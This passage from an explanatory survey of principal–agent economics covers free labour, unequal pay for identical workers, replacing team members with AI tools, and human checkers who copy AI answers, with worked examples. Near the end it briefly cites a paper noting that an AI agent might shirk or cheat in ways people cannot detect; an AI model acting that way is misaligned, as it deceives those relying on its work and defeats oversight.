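Whether the cost of effort is steeper than quadratic also matters in contests. Trevisan studies groups whose members differ in ability and whose managers divide a private prize among them to maximize the group's chance of winning. If the cost is less steep than quadratic, effort responds so strongly to a larger share that the manager should give the whole prize to the most able member. If it is steeper, the cost of large efforts rises so fast that the manager should spread the prize, at least when costs are powers of effort.

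Suppose one member is twice as able as the other, meaning that the same effort costs them half as much. The manager should give the abler member 59% of the prize if costs rise with the fourth power of effort, 67% if they rise with the third, and 80% if they rise with the power 2.5. With a quadratic cost, the abler member should get everything. The other member then has no stake and makes no effort, but giving them any share would lower the group's chance of winning.

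## A principal who gains by refusing free help

In the two-worker game, worker 2 stopped working when a free tool took over part of the job, because a fixed stake no longer covered the cost of effort. A principal who sets the pay can respond by promising more. But then the free help raises the wage bill, and the principal may earn more by refusing the help.

Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan discovered this effect in *Free-Riding and Free-Labor in Combinatorial Agency* (2009), using the model they introduced in *Combinatorial Agency* (2006). A principal hires several workers for a project that either succeeds or fails. Each worker chooses whether to make an effort, which is costly and raises the chance of success. The principal cannot observe effort, so she can pay only for success. She also cannot fine anyone for failure.

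If effort costs a worker c and raises the chance of success by Δ, a promise of p upon success makes the effort worth pΔ to that worker. The cheapest promise that gets the worker to work is therefore

p = c/Δ.

The less difference a worker makes, the more the principal has to promise.

### A worker and a free helper

Suppose Ines is about to launch a program with a fault. The launch is worth 8 to her if someone fixes the fault first, and nothing otherwise. Jonas fixes it with probability 0.8 if he makes an effort, which costs him 1, and never fixes it if he doesn't. Kim, a volunteer, fixes it with probability 0.5 at no cost to anyone. Ines sees only whether the launch succeeds, not who fixed the fault.

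Without Kim, Jonas's effort raises the chance of success from 0 to 0.8, so Ines must promise him 1/0.8 = 1.25. With Kim, it raises the chance only from 0.5 to 0.9, so she must promise him 1/0.4 = 2.5.

| Arrangement | Chance of success | Promise to Jonas | Ines's payoff | Jonas's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim helps, Jonas works | 0.9 | 2.50 | 4.95 | 1.25 | 6.20 |
| Kim helps, Jonas is idle | 0.5 | 0 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
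| No Kim, Jonas works | 0.8 | 1.25 | 5.40 | 0 | 5.40 |

Ines does best by refusing Kim's help. Kim would add 0.1 to the chance of success, which is worth 0.8 to Ines, but Jonas's expected pay would rise by 1.25, from 1 to 2.25. With Kim's help, Jonas could do nothing and still collect 2.5 half the time, an average of 1.25, so Ines has to leave him at least 1.25 net of effort when he works.

If Ines accepted Kim's help but still promised Jonas only 1.25, his effort would be worth 0.5 to him and cost him 1. He would stop working, and Ines would be left with 3.38.

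Ines gains by refusing Kim's help only because she cannot observe effort. If she could, she would pay Jonas exactly 1 for working, with or without Kim, and would earn 6.2 with Kim and 5.4 without.

The best arrangement depends on v, the value of a successful launch:

- If v is below 3.33, Ines keeps Kim and pays Jonas nothing.
- If v is between 3.33 and 12.5, she refuses Kim's help and pays Jonas.
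- If v is above 12.5, she keeps Kim and pays Jonas the higher promise, because the extra chance of success is now worth more than the extra pay.

Refusing Kim's help can raise the total payoff. If Ines had to accept it, she would pay Jonas only when v was at least 5.625, and below that value he would do nothing. At v = 5, for example, the total payoff is 2.5 if Kim helps and Jonas is idle, but 3 if Ines refuses Kim and pays Jonas. Above 5.625, refusal reduces the total, and Ines gains at Jonas's expense.

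If Ines promises Jonas exactly c/Δ, he is indifferent between working and resting. This tie is harmless because she can break it by promising him a cent more.

### How much free help can cost

Babaioff and colleagues measure the loss by the "price of free labour". This is the principal's payoff when she may refuse free help divided by her payoff when she must use it, at the project value that makes the ratio largest. For Ines, the ratio peaks at 1.24 when the project is worth 5.625, where she earns 3.5 without Kim and 2.81 with her.

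The next table varies Kim's chance of fixing the fault and leaves Jonas as he was.

| Kim's chance of success | Project values at which refusal pays | Price of free labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.27 to 6.31 | 1.79 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 to 6.94 | 1.68 |
| 0.5 | 3.33 to 12.5 | 1.24 |
| 0.7 | 10 to 20.8 | 1.06 |
| Above 0.76 | none | 1 |

The ratio is highest for the weakest helper, but the sums are then small. If Jonas's effort always succeeded and Kim's chance of success were 0.01, the ratio would peak at 1.99, when the project is worth 1.02. Ines would earn about 0.02 without Kim and 0.01 with her. As with the weak AI tool, the loss is proportionally large only when the work was barely worth doing.

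The paper does not prove a general upper limit on the price of free labour. The ratio stays below 2 when, as here, there is one free helper and one paid worker who always fails without effort.

In the paper's example, the free labour comes from an unpaid worker. Either of two workers can complete the project, and each succeeds with probability 0.8 with effort, which costs the worker 1, and 0.2 without it. At a project value of 4, a principal who pays only one worker earns 1.61 if the other stays and 1.87 if she removes the other. Babaioff and colleagues write that removal is worthwhile for values from 3.04 to 118.75, but their payment rule gives a range of about 3.03 to 10.4. Paying both workers becomes worthwhile at 118.75.

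Extra sellers can cost a buyer money even when no effort is hidden. Chen, Elkind and Gravin study auctions in which a buyer needs a combination of services, such as the links of a route. Under some auction rules, the buyer may pay less by barring some of the sellers.

### When free help is safe

Free help is safe when efforts are complements. Suppose the launch requires two separate parts, one from Jonas and one from Kim, and Kim can work carelessly or carefully at no cost. Her part succeeds with probability 0.5 if she is careless and 0.75 if she is careful. Her care increases the effect of Jonas's effort on the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6, so the promise he needs falls from 2.5 to 1.67. The chance of success also rises, and Ines's payoff goes from 2.2 to 3.8.

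Babaioff and colleagues prove that when agents' efforts are complements, the principal never gains by wasting free labour, so the price of free labour is 1.

The paper also covers projects in which each worker has a separate subtask that succeeds or fails independently. For these projects, the guarantee holds for every choice of probabilities under only one rule, which is that all the subtasks that matter must succeed. Under any other rule, some probabilities raise the price of free labour above a fixed number greater than 1.

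The proof uses a smaller project inside the larger one, in which either of two workers is enough. When a project needs two successes out of three and one subtask is almost certain to succeed, the project needs just one of the other two, and the principal may gain by removing a worker. Free help isn't harmful in every such project, however. Ines should always accept Kim if Kim is at least as likely as Jonas to fix the fault.

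*Mixed Strategies in Combinatorial Agency* (Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan, 2014) finds the same boundary when workers choose at random whether to work. The principal cannot gain from this randomising if efforts are complements, but under any other subtask rule she can for some probabilities. With two workers, randomising at most doubles her payoff. It also makes the outcome less stable, because workers who randomise are indifferent between working and not working.

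Complements and substitutes also lead to different hiring decisions. *Combinatorial Agency* shows that, with identical workers, a principal who needs every subtask to succeed pays either everyone or no one. If one success is enough, she starts paying workers one at a time as the project becomes more valuable. With the probabilities from the paper's two-worker example and no option to remove a worker, a principal who needs both successes starts paying both workers when the project is worth 4.44. If either success is enough, she starts paying one worker at 3.65 and the second only at 118.75.

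Hidden effort still causes other losses under complementarity. The same paper finds that when every subtask must succeed, the ratio of total surplus with observable effort to total surplus with hidden effort tends to infinity as the number of workers grows.

### Dividing work within a firm

A firm can waste free labour by how it organises its staff. Babaioff and colleagues consider a product with two parts, A and B, and two workers for each part. The firm could form two teams, each with one A worker and one B worker, and succeed if either team completes both parts. Or it could pool the work, so that any finished A can go with any finished B.

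Pooling makes success more likely for the same effort, since the project also succeeds when one team has only a good A and the other only a good B. But it makes each worker easier to replace. The table uses success probabilities of 0.8 with effort and 0.2 without, an effort cost of 1 and a project value of 110.

| | Separate teams | Pooled work |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if all four work | 0.87 | 0.92 |
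| Promise needed for each of the four | 5.79 | 8.68 |
| Firm's payoff if it pays all four | 75.6 | 69.4 |
| Firm's highest payoff | 75.6, paying all four | 74.1, paying one A and one B worker |

The firm therefore does better with separate teams, even if it could pool their parts for free. Pooling becomes better once the project is worth more than about 231, because the higher chance of success then outweighs the extra pay. Babaioff and colleagues compare the connection between the teams to a worker who can pass parts across at no cost but whom the principal asks not to.

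### The cost of making work the only equilibrium

These results assume that if a payment scheme has several equilibria, the principal can suggest the best one and the workers will follow. The assumption hardly matters when Ines has only Jonas to motivate, but it matters a great deal when she pays several workers whose efforts are complements.

In *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2020) explain the problem using an example of two workers, here called Lena and Marc, who each have a task. The project succeeds only if both tasks do. A task always succeeds if its worker makes an effort, and otherwise succeeds with some lower probability, say one half. Effort costs 1.

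If Marc works, Lena's effort raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 1, so a promise of 2 is just enough to get her to work. Suppose the principal promises each of them 2.10 to avoid a tie. The table gives Lena's payoff first.

| | Marc works | Marc is idle |
|---|---|---|
| Lena works | 1.10, 1.10 | 0.05, 1.05 |
| Lena is idle | 1.05, 0.05 | 0.53, 0.53 |

Lena and Marc both working is a strict equilibrium, and so is both doing nothing. When Marc is idle, Lena's effort raises the chance of success only from 0.25 to 0.5, which is worth about 0.53 to her, less than the effort costs.

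Eyal Winter's scheme, mentioned with the two-worker game, rules out joint idleness by making one worker willing to work even if the other doesn't. Here the principal must promise that worker slightly more than 4, and the other then needs only slightly more than 2. The total is about 6, compared with 4 if the principal could rely on the good equilibrium.

If the 6 were split equally, at 3 each, a worker with an idle colleague would gain 0.75 from effort that costs 1, so joint idleness would remain an equilibrium. Ruling it out with equal pay would take more than 4 each, or more than 8 in total. The cheapest scheme therefore pays identical workers unequally, although it doesn't matter which of them gets more.

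Winter (2004) proved in *Incentives and Discrimination* that the cheapest such scheme pays each of several identical workers a different amount if and only if the project has increasing returns. Returns are increasing when each additional worker who makes an effort adds more to the chance of success than the one before. With three workers like Lena and Marc, the promises are 8, 4 and 2. With ten, they add up to 2,046, compared with 20 if the principal could assume the good equilibrium.

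Tiny differences in workers' effort costs can determine who is promised the most. In an example from lecture slides, Winter gives three workers effort costs of 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002. The unique best scheme promises them about 8, 4 and 2 respectively.

Unequal pay can also be best when the principal can choose the equilibrium. *Incentive Design with Spillovers* (Dasaratha, Golub and Shah, 2024) makes that assumption and finds that pay becomes more unequal as efforts become easier to substitute, because the principal concentrates incentives on the more productive workers. In Winter's model, by contrast, the inequality comes from complementarity and arises among equally productive workers.

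When efforts are substitutes, it costs the principal almost nothing extra to guarantee that everyone works. Hatakeyama (2025), in *Incentives and discrimination*, shows that the principal need only add any small amount to the ordinary promise of c/Δ, with Δ calculated as if everyone else works. A worker makes more difference when colleagues are idle, and so has even more reason to work. In projects like Ines's, where one success is enough, the case for refusing free help therefore doesn't depend on choosing a favourable equilibrium.

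### Ways to avoid unequal pay

Winter's result assumes that workers choose separately and at the same time, and know what the others earn. If Lena and Marc could agree to change their choices together, promises of just over 2 would be enough, because each would prefer both working to both staying idle. Winter's slides note that the principal can also pay less if the workers move one after another.

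Keeping pay secret can also lower the principal's expected total. In one of Halac and colleagues' schemes, the principal promises Lena either 4 or 2, each with probability one half, and tells only her which it is. Marc knows that Lena will certainly work if she is promised 4, so 2.67 is enough to make him work, and Lena will then work even if she is promised 2. The expected total is 5.67 instead of 6. Adding more uncertainty about who has the high promise brings the total close to 5.33, with almost exactly 2.67 for each worker.

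When contracts are secret, paying identical workers equally is cheapest. The saving disappears if workers can show one another their contracts, and Halac and colleagues suggest this is one reason firms discourage staff from discussing pay. *Unraveling Coordination Problems* (2023) adds uncertainty to Winter's model and also finds that identical workers receive identical rewards.

A principal who can observe each worker's actions has an easier solution. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* describes a scheme that treats workers equally and makes work the only equilibrium. The extra bonuses can be arbitrarily small, but each worker's reward must depend on the observed actions of the others.

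Hatakeyama suggests dividing the work differently instead. Suppose two consultants prepare an analysis and a report, and the project's chance of success equals the completed share of the less finished task. If each consultant takes one task, either one's work is useless without the other's. But if each does half of both tasks, each adds 50 percentage points to the chance of success whatever the other does. With an effort cost of 1, promising each consultant slightly more than 2 for success then makes both working the only equilibrium.

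## A manager who can replace workers with a machine

A manager who has a machine must decide whether to use it and whether to keep the workers. Replacing one worker can affect the others. In Taitler and Ben-Porat's model, where the workers' stakes are fixed, it can make another worker stop working. In *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim, 2025), where the manager can adjust pay, it can make the remaining workers more expensive.

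### Choosing the team

In the full version of Taitler and Ben-Porat's game, the manager moves first and picks a team. The AI tool fills each empty place for free and contributes as much as a worker who uses it and makes no effort. The manager keeps the stakes of the workers left out. The chosen team then plays the effort game described earlier and, by assumption, reaches its largest equilibrium.

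The manager never gains by keeping an idle worker, because dismissing them saves their stake without changing the tool's contribution or the other workers' incentives. In the earlier example with stakes of 0.3, the tool led worker 2 to stop working. Dismissing worker 2 leaves output at 3.58 and raises the manager's payoff from 1.43 to 2.50. This outcome, in which worker 1 works fully and the manager keeps only worker 1, is an equilibrium when the manager and the workers choose at the same time, although Taitler and Ben-Porat write that the example has none in that case.

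### When replacing one worker stops another

The decision is harder when the worker does contribute something. Suppose each of two workers has a stake of 0.4, which leaves the manager 0.2. With the tool, output is

5e₁√(e₂ + 0.2).

The tool can do part of worker 2's job but none of worker 1's. Worker 1's cost of effort is √e₁, and worker 2's is 1.8e₂. In the largest equilibrium, worker 1 works fully and worker 2's effort is about 0.11.

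| | Worker 1's effort | Output | Manager's share | Manager's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both workers on the team | 1 | 2.78 | 20% | 0.56 |
| Worker 2 replaced, worker 1's effort unchanged | 1 | 2.24 | 60% | 1.34 |
| Worker 2 replaced, worker 1 responds | 0 | 0 | 60% | 0 |

If the manager replaces worker 2 with the tool, worker 1 stops working and the manager gets nothing. Full effort brings worker 1 1.11 when worker 2 is on the team but only 0.89 when the tool has worker 2's job, which is less than the effort's disutility of 1. If worker 1 kept working at full effort, the replacement would more than double the manager's payoff, because output would fall by only a fifth while the manager's share tripled.

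Taitler and Ben-Porat call a team stable if the manager could not gain by removing members while everyone's effort stayed the same. In Proposition 5.2, they use this example to show that the best team need not be stable. The manager would get 1.34 by dismissing worker 2 after worker 1 had finished the job. Worker 1 would never start if they expected that, so the manager benefits from being able to commit to the team in advance.

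The manager would do better still by raising worker 1's stake from 0.4 to 0.45, which is just enough to make full effort worthwhile for worker 1 even with the tool in worker 2's place. The manager can then dismiss worker 2 and keep 55% of 2.24, or 1.23.

### Keeping someone who adds almost nothing

Proposition 5.3 extends this idea by showing that the best team can include a worker who adds almost nothing to what the tool would contribute. Suppose the tool alone supplies 0.95 of a unit towards worker 2's job, and worker 2's effort raises this to 1.05. Output is four times this amount multiplied by worker 1's effort. Each worker has a stake of a quarter, and worker 1's effort costs 1 per unit.

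With worker 2 on the team, worker 1 earns 1.05 from full effort, a net gain of 0.05. With only the tool, worker 1 would lose 0.05 by making the same effort and therefore does nothing. The manager gets 2.1 by keeping worker 2 and zero by replacing them. Worker 2 collects 1.05 for effort that costs 0.05.

Taitler and Ben-Porat show that worker 2's addition, here 0.1, can be any positive amount ε. The manager's payoff is then 2 + ε, misprinted as 1 + ε in their proof. As with the weak tool, a tiny difference matters because someone is close to indifferent, in this case worker 1. A slightly larger stake again removes the problem. With a stake of 0.27, worker 1 works even if the tool does worker 2's whole job, and the manager keeps 73% of 3.8, about 2.77.

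Even if the manager keeps worker 2, the workers may both stay idle. If worker 1 is idle, worker 2 has no reason to work, and worker 1 would lose by working alone. Joint idleness is therefore a strict equilibrium of the full team. The larger stake eliminates this equilibrium because worker 1 then gains from working whatever worker 2 does.

### How hard the choice is

A worker's value depends on who else is on the team, so the manager can't judge workers one at a time. Twelve workers can form 4,096 different teams, counting the empty one, and each extra worker doubles the number. Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that choosing the best team is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as the number of workers grows. A fast method would also quickly solve many other problems that people believe to be hard.

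Their proof translates a known hard problem into a choice of team. Suppose some pairs of workers are compatible and others are not. Each compatible pair on the team produces 1 unit of output, and nothing else produces anything. If every worker has a stake of 5/21, the manager's payoff from a team whose members are all compatible is

- 0.52 with two members, who form one pair,
- 0.86 with three members, who form three pairs, and
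- 0.29 with four members, who form six pairs but leave the manager only 1/21 of the output.

The manager can therefore get 0.86 only if three of the workers are all compatible with one another. With other stakes, the best group size can be four or forty. Deciding whether a network contains a mutually compatible group of a given size is the clique problem, which is NP-complete.

In this proof, workers lose nothing by exerting effort and the tool contributes nothing, so the difficulty comes entirely from finding people who fit together. But as in the two-worker game without the tool, one worker's effort achieves nothing when everyone else is idle, so it is also an equilibrium for the whole team to do nothing. If teams played this equilibrium, every team would be worth zero and the manager's choice would be trivial.

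The problem becomes manageable when output is linear, meaning a weighted sum of the contributions. A worker's effort then doesn't depend on who else is on the team, so hiring someone adds a fixed amount to output and requires giving them a fixed stake. For any total stake the manager is willing to give away, choosing the team is like packing a knapsack with the most valuable items under a weight limit. The manager solves this problem for each possible total and compares the results. If stakes are whole percentages, this takes roughly 10,000 steps per worker. For 100 workers that is about a million steps, while checking every team would take more than 10³⁰ steps.

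In the linear case, the best team is also stable. The other workers don't react when someone leaves, so the manager gains as much from a removal as expected. If only a few workers' contributions interact, the manager can try every combination of those few and solve a knapsack problem for the rest.

### Twelve workers in a simulation

Taitler and Ben-Porat generated 10,000 random instances with twelve workers and checked every team in each to see what the best teams look like when contributions interact strongly. Output was the product of all twelve contributions. With the tool, worker i contributed √(αᵢeᵢ + βᵢ) at a cost of δᵢeᵢ, where α, β and δ were random numbers between 0 and 1. The workers divided a random total stake in random proportions.

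The best team had ten to twelve members in about 70% of the instances. In most of the others, the best team was empty, and best teams of one to eight members were very rare. When the best team was full, it was also stable only about 5% of the time.

Taitler and Ben-Porat then let a short-sighted manager remove workers without accounting for how the others would react. The remaining workers adjusted their efforts, and the process repeated until the team was stable. About 80% of the instances ended with no team. The best team was empty to begin with in at most about 30% of instances, so in at least half of all instances the removals emptied the team even though keeping some workers would have been better.

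The paper's explanation uses the ratio of the output that would be lost by replacing a worker, with efforts unchanged, to that worker's stake. Proposition 5.4 shows that this ratio never rises for the remaining workers as the team shrinks, which makes each of them look less worth keeping. But the ratio needed to justify keeping a worker falls, because output is lower and the manager's share is larger. A cascade is therefore possible, but it doesn't follow from the proposition alone.

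More seriously, the percentages don't seem to fit the set-up the paper describes. Since the best team never includes an idle worker, the full team can be best only if all twelve make an effort. In an average instance, every α, β and δ is 0.5 and the workers together hold half the output, or about 0.04 each. Even if the other eleven work fully, full effort raises a worker's pay by only about 0.012, and it costs 0.5. Smaller efforts also leave the worker worse off. So nobody makes an effort, and the manager's best team is empty. Some random draws make effort more worthwhile, but far too few to make teams of ten or more the best choice 70% of the time. Perhaps the simulation used lower costs or larger benefits than the text states. Until that is clear, the simulation is weak evidence of how often these patterns occur, though the worked examples still show that they can.

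### Workers who see one another's effort

In the examples so far, the tool causes trouble because it does worker 2's job less well than worker 2 would, which lowers the return to worker 1's effort. Cheng and colleagues assume a machine that does the job as well as a person and never shirks. It still causes trouble, because workers who see one another's effort help keep one another working, and a machine that always works interferes with this.

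Their model builds on Winter's *Transparency and incentives among peers* (2010), which shows that if efforts are complements, a principal pays less for effort when workers can see more of what their colleagues do. The reason is clearest with two workers, as in the opening example of Winter's earlier working paper, *Co-location and Incentives* (2006).

Effort costs Lena and Marc 1 each, and each task succeeds half the time without it. When they chose at the same time, each needed a promise of 2 to work. If Marc instead sees whether Lena has worked before he decides, he still needs 2. But if Lena is idle, he will be idle too, because his effort would raise the chance of success only from 0.25 to 0.5. Lena's idleness therefore cuts the chance of success from 1 to 0.25, so a promise of 1.33 is enough to make her work.

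The total falls from 4 to 3.33. With slightly higher promises, both working is also the only outcome if each worker chooses sensibly at every stage. Guaranteeing this outcome cost about 6 when they chose at the same time.

Winter proves that it doesn't matter whether a worker sees a colleague's effort directly or through its effect on someone in between. A chain in which each worker sees only the previous one's effort therefore costs the principal no more than any other arrangement. The principal pays the most when no worker sees any colleague's effort.

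The benefit disappears if efforts are substitutes. A worker who sees a colleague idling has more reason to work in that case, so the threat to stop working isn't credible. Winter concludes that a firm should seat together people who work on different stages of the same product, not people who do the same job on different products. The working paper also cites a study in which software teams that shared a "war room" were twice as productive as teams in ordinary offices, though easier communication could also explain the difference.

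### What a dependable machine costs

Suppose Nora translates a manual, then Oskar edits it, then Petra lays it out. Oskar and Petra can each see whether the person before them made an effort. The manual succeeds with probability 0.8 if all three make an effort, 0.4 if one doesn't, 0.2 if two don't and 0.1 if none does. Effort costs each of them c, and the manager can pay them only if the manual succeeds.

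If Nora is idle, Oskar and Petra stop too, and the chance of success falls from 0.8 to 0.1, so Nora needs a promise of c/0.7. If Oskar is idle, only Petra follows, so he needs c/0.6. Nobody comes after Petra, so her idleness lowers the chance of success the least, and she needs c/0.4. People later in the chain are therefore paid more for the same effort.

The manager can replace one of the workers with a machine that always works and also costs c. Everyone knows who has been replaced. The table shows the manager's expected cost, in multiples of c.

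| | No machine | Petra replaced | Nora replaced | Oskar replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora's place | 1.14 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Oskar's place | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| Petra's place | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Total | 4.48 | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.00 |

Replacing Petra, who costs 2c, with the machine, which costs c, saves the manager only 0.14c, because Oskar's and Nora's expected pay has to rise. The machine works even when Oskar doesn't, so his idleness now leaves a 0.4 chance of success instead of 0.2, and his expected pay has to rise by 0.67c. Nora's rises by 0.19c for the same reason.

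Replacing Nora saves the same amount. She is cheaper than Petra, but no one comes before her whose pay would have to rise.

Replacing Oskar raises the total cost by 0.52c, even though he costs more than the machine. If Nora is idle, the machine works anyway, so Petra sees finished work and carries on. Nora's idleness then affects only her own task, which makes her as expensive as Petra.

### Replacing people at random

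Cheng and colleagues find that the manager can do better by choosing at random whom to replace, announcing the odds and keeping the result secret. Suppose the machine replaces Nora on half of the projects and Petra on the other half. Oskar needs a promise of 1.67c if he knows it has replaced Nora and 2.5c if he knows it has replaced Petra, an average of 2.08c. If he knows only the odds, 2c is enough. The required promise rises faster and faster as Oskar's idleness becomes less damaging, so paying him for the average case is cheaper than paying him for each case separately.

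In this example, the best odds are 45% for Nora and 55% for Petra, and they save the manager 0.21c. The next table shows the effect on the workers, again in multiples of c. Net earnings are average pay minus the cost of effort, including projects on which the machine takes over.

| | Promise without the machine | Promise with it | Net earnings without the machine | Net earnings with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
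| Nora | 1.43 | 1.67 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Oskar | 1.67 | 2.04 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Petra | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

Most of this pattern holds generally. For any team of three or more, the best plan sometimes replaces at least one worker, but never replaces any worker with certainty. For teams of three, Cheng and colleagues prove that the middle worker is never replaced, and that the last worker is replaced at least as often as the first. The promised pay of the first two workers goes up and the last worker's stays the same, so the gap between the highest and lowest wage shrinks. The middle worker always ends up better off and the last worker worse off, while the first may end up better or worse off.

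The paper summarises this result as higher average wages and less inequality. That is true of the promised wages, but the workers' combined net earnings in the example fall from 1.48c to 1.27c. The chance of success is still 0.8, and the machine's effort costs as much as a person's, so everything the manager saves comes from the workers.

### Leaving the machine unused

The manager may also prefer to leave the machine unused some of the time. If it is always in use, whenever Nora has not been replaced she knows that Petra has been. If Nora doesn't work, the chance of success still can't fall below 0.2, because the machine will do Petra's work. If the machine sometimes replaces nobody, the chance could fall further, so Nora has a stronger reason to work.

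Write p₀, p₁ and p₃ for the chance of success with zero, one and three efforts. Cheng and colleagues prove that in a team of three, the manager leaves some capacity unused exactly when

p₁² > p₀p₃.

This means the first effort raises the chance of success by a larger factor than the other two together. In the example, p₁² is 0.04 and p₀p₃ is 0.08, so the manager uses the machine on every project. If the chance of success with no effort were 0.02 instead of 0.1, the best plan would replace Petra on 58% of projects, Nora on 2% and nobody on the other 40%. But this would save the manager only about 0.01c compared with the best plan that always uses the machine.

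### What the results depend on

The case for random replacement depends on secrecy. If workers can see who has been replaced before they choose their efforts, and the manager sets pay accordingly, randomising saves nothing compared with simply replacing Nora or Petra. Cheng and colleagues defend the assumption of secrecy with an experiment by Yan and colleagues, in which people working in groups correctly identified their AI teammates only 31% of the time. The assumption is plausible for colleagues who only exchange files, but in a small office Oskar would probably notice if Petra had been replaced.

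The manager also has just one machine. With three, they would replace everyone and pay 3c, since machines need no incentives. With more than one machine but fewer machines than workers, the best fixed plan keeps the remaining people next to one another in the chain. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes a reason to keep the machines together too. When AI does several adjacent steps, a person needs to check only the last one. Placing all the machines at one end of the chain keeps both the people and the machines together.

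The manager also cannot gain by giving the machine part of someone's job. In an extension of the model, a machine that does a third of Oskar's tasks reduces his effort by a third, but makes his idleness a third less likely to be noticed. His total pay stays the same, and the manager has to pay for the machine as well.

The assumption that AI never shirks is more open to question. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that designers can try to remove an AI agent's incentives to shirk, but that the agent might cheat in ways people cannot detect. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen add that AI agents' responses to incentives are less clear than people's, and that the interests of the companies providing the agents also matter.

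Cheng and colleagues consider a machine that the manager can program to stop whenever the previous worker has been idle, as Petra would. The manager would choose this over a machine that always works, because it can replace Petra without making idleness any safer for Nora or Oskar. Their pay stays the same, so the manager replaces Petra on every project and saves the full 1.0c.

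## Paying one worker who can copy an AI's answer

The machine in Cheng and colleagues' model does its job as well as a person, but most AI tools make mistakes, so firms pay people to check them. A checker can save effort by copying the AI's answer, which is usually right. If the checker does this, a firm that pays for correct answers is paying mostly for the AI's work.

### The price of a check

Suppose Rosa pays Tomas to label photographs of insects. An AI tool proposes a label for each one and is wrong with probability p. With effort e, Tomas catches and corrects a wrong label with probability q(e), so the label he submits is correct with probability

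1 − p(1 − q(e)).

Rosa pays him R for each correct label. He increases his effort until the extra pay no longer covers the extra cost:

Rpq′(e) = c′(e).

The error rate p appears on the left because effort changes the result only when the AI is wrong. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) uses this as its basic model. In its simplest version, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, so Tomas chooses e = Rp. The table shows what it costs Rosa to get an effort of 0.5, which catches half of the AI's errors.

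| AI's error rate (p) | Reward per correct label (R) | Average pay per label | Errors caught per 1,000 labels | Pay per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 250 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 4.75 | 50 | 95 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 49.75 | 5 | 9,950 |

Tomas's effort costs him 0.125 per label in every row. In the last row he would earn 49.5 per label by copying the AI every time, so nearly all of Rosa's money pays for answers he did not improve.

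If Rosa keeps the reward at 5, a better AI can make the labels worse. When the AI's error rate is 20%, Tomas checks everything and no errors remain. When it is 10%, he makes half the effort, and 5% of the labels are wrong. The share of wrong labels falls as the AI improves further, but it is still 3.75% when the AI's error rate is 5%.

With a linear cost, effort drops suddenly as the AI improves. If effort costs Tomas 0.5 per unit and the reward is 5, he checks everything when the AI's error rate p is above 0.1 and nothing when it is below. If the error rate then falls from 11% to 9%, the accuracy of the labels falls from 100% to 91%.

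If the AI is never wrong, effort doesn't improve the answer, so idleness does no harm. A worker who finds checking at all burdensome stops doing it, however large the reward. A worker who doesn't is indifferent between checking and not checking, like Gita when the sensor always works.

Workers who can also do the whole job themselves may switch just as abruptly. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses between working alone, handing the task to an AI, and handing it over and checking the result. In the main numerical example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker. If the worker is too bad at spotting errors for checking to be worthwhile, working alone brings an average of 1.4 more than handing the task over, before counting effort. Such a worker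 does the whole task if the effort lowers their payoff by slightly less than 1.4, and none of it if the effort lowers it by slightly more. If the effort would lower it by 2.5, handing the task over leaves the worker 1.1 better off and the employer 1.85 worse off.

### The contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon (2025) named this problem the human–AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, which summarizes their research, lists three things a firm may rationally do even when a person and an AI together would produce the best outcome: limit or delay its use of AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

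Each of these can happen in Rosa's problem. Suppose a correct label is worth 100 to her and a wrong one is worth nothing, and she chooses the reward that leaves her with the most after paying the worker.

| AI's error rate | Best reward | Tomas's effort | Final accuracy | Rosa's payoff | Tomas's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 100% | 98 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 100% | 95 | 4.5 |
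| 10% | 5 | 0.5 | 95% | 90.25 | 4.6 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 95% | 95 | 0 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 99% | 99 | 0 |

An AI that is wrong half the time is worth more to Rosa than one that is wrong a tenth of the time, because she can pay Tomas less to make an effort. Once the error rate is down to 5%, she stops paying for checks. A nearly perfect AI is best for her, so the paradox that a more accurate AI can leave her worse off applies mostly to the middle of the range of error rates.

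This pattern occurs only if Tomas's effort is hidden and Rosa cannot pay him less than zero (limited liability). If she could observe his effort, she would pay him 0.5 for checking everything and keep 99.5 in every row of the table.

She could also keep 99.5 if effort were hidden but Tomas could pay fines and didn't mind risk. To get an effort of 0.5 at an error rate of 1%, for example, she could pay him 0.375 for each correct label and charge him 49.625 for each wrong one. A correct label still earns him 50 more than a wrong one, so he works just as hard, but his average pay is only 0.125, which equals the cost of his effort. But the fine and the variance of his pay both grow as the AI improves, so a worker who dislikes risk would want more and more compensation, even without limited liability.

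Rosa can save a lot of money if the AI's errors are predictable. Suppose its error rate is 1% overall, but all the errors are in photographs of beetles, which make up a tenth of the collection. The error rate for beetles is then 10%, so Rosa can get half the errors corrected by paying 5 for each correct beetle label and nothing for the rest. Her average cost over the whole collection is 0.475 per label instead of 49.75. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* likewise recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. In it, Cachon calls knowing when to let the AI take a task a "third skill", besides reviewing its output and fixing it. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, similarly find that the best policy automates the cases in which the AI is confident and leaves the uncertain ones to people.

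### Can a cleverer reward avoid the problem?

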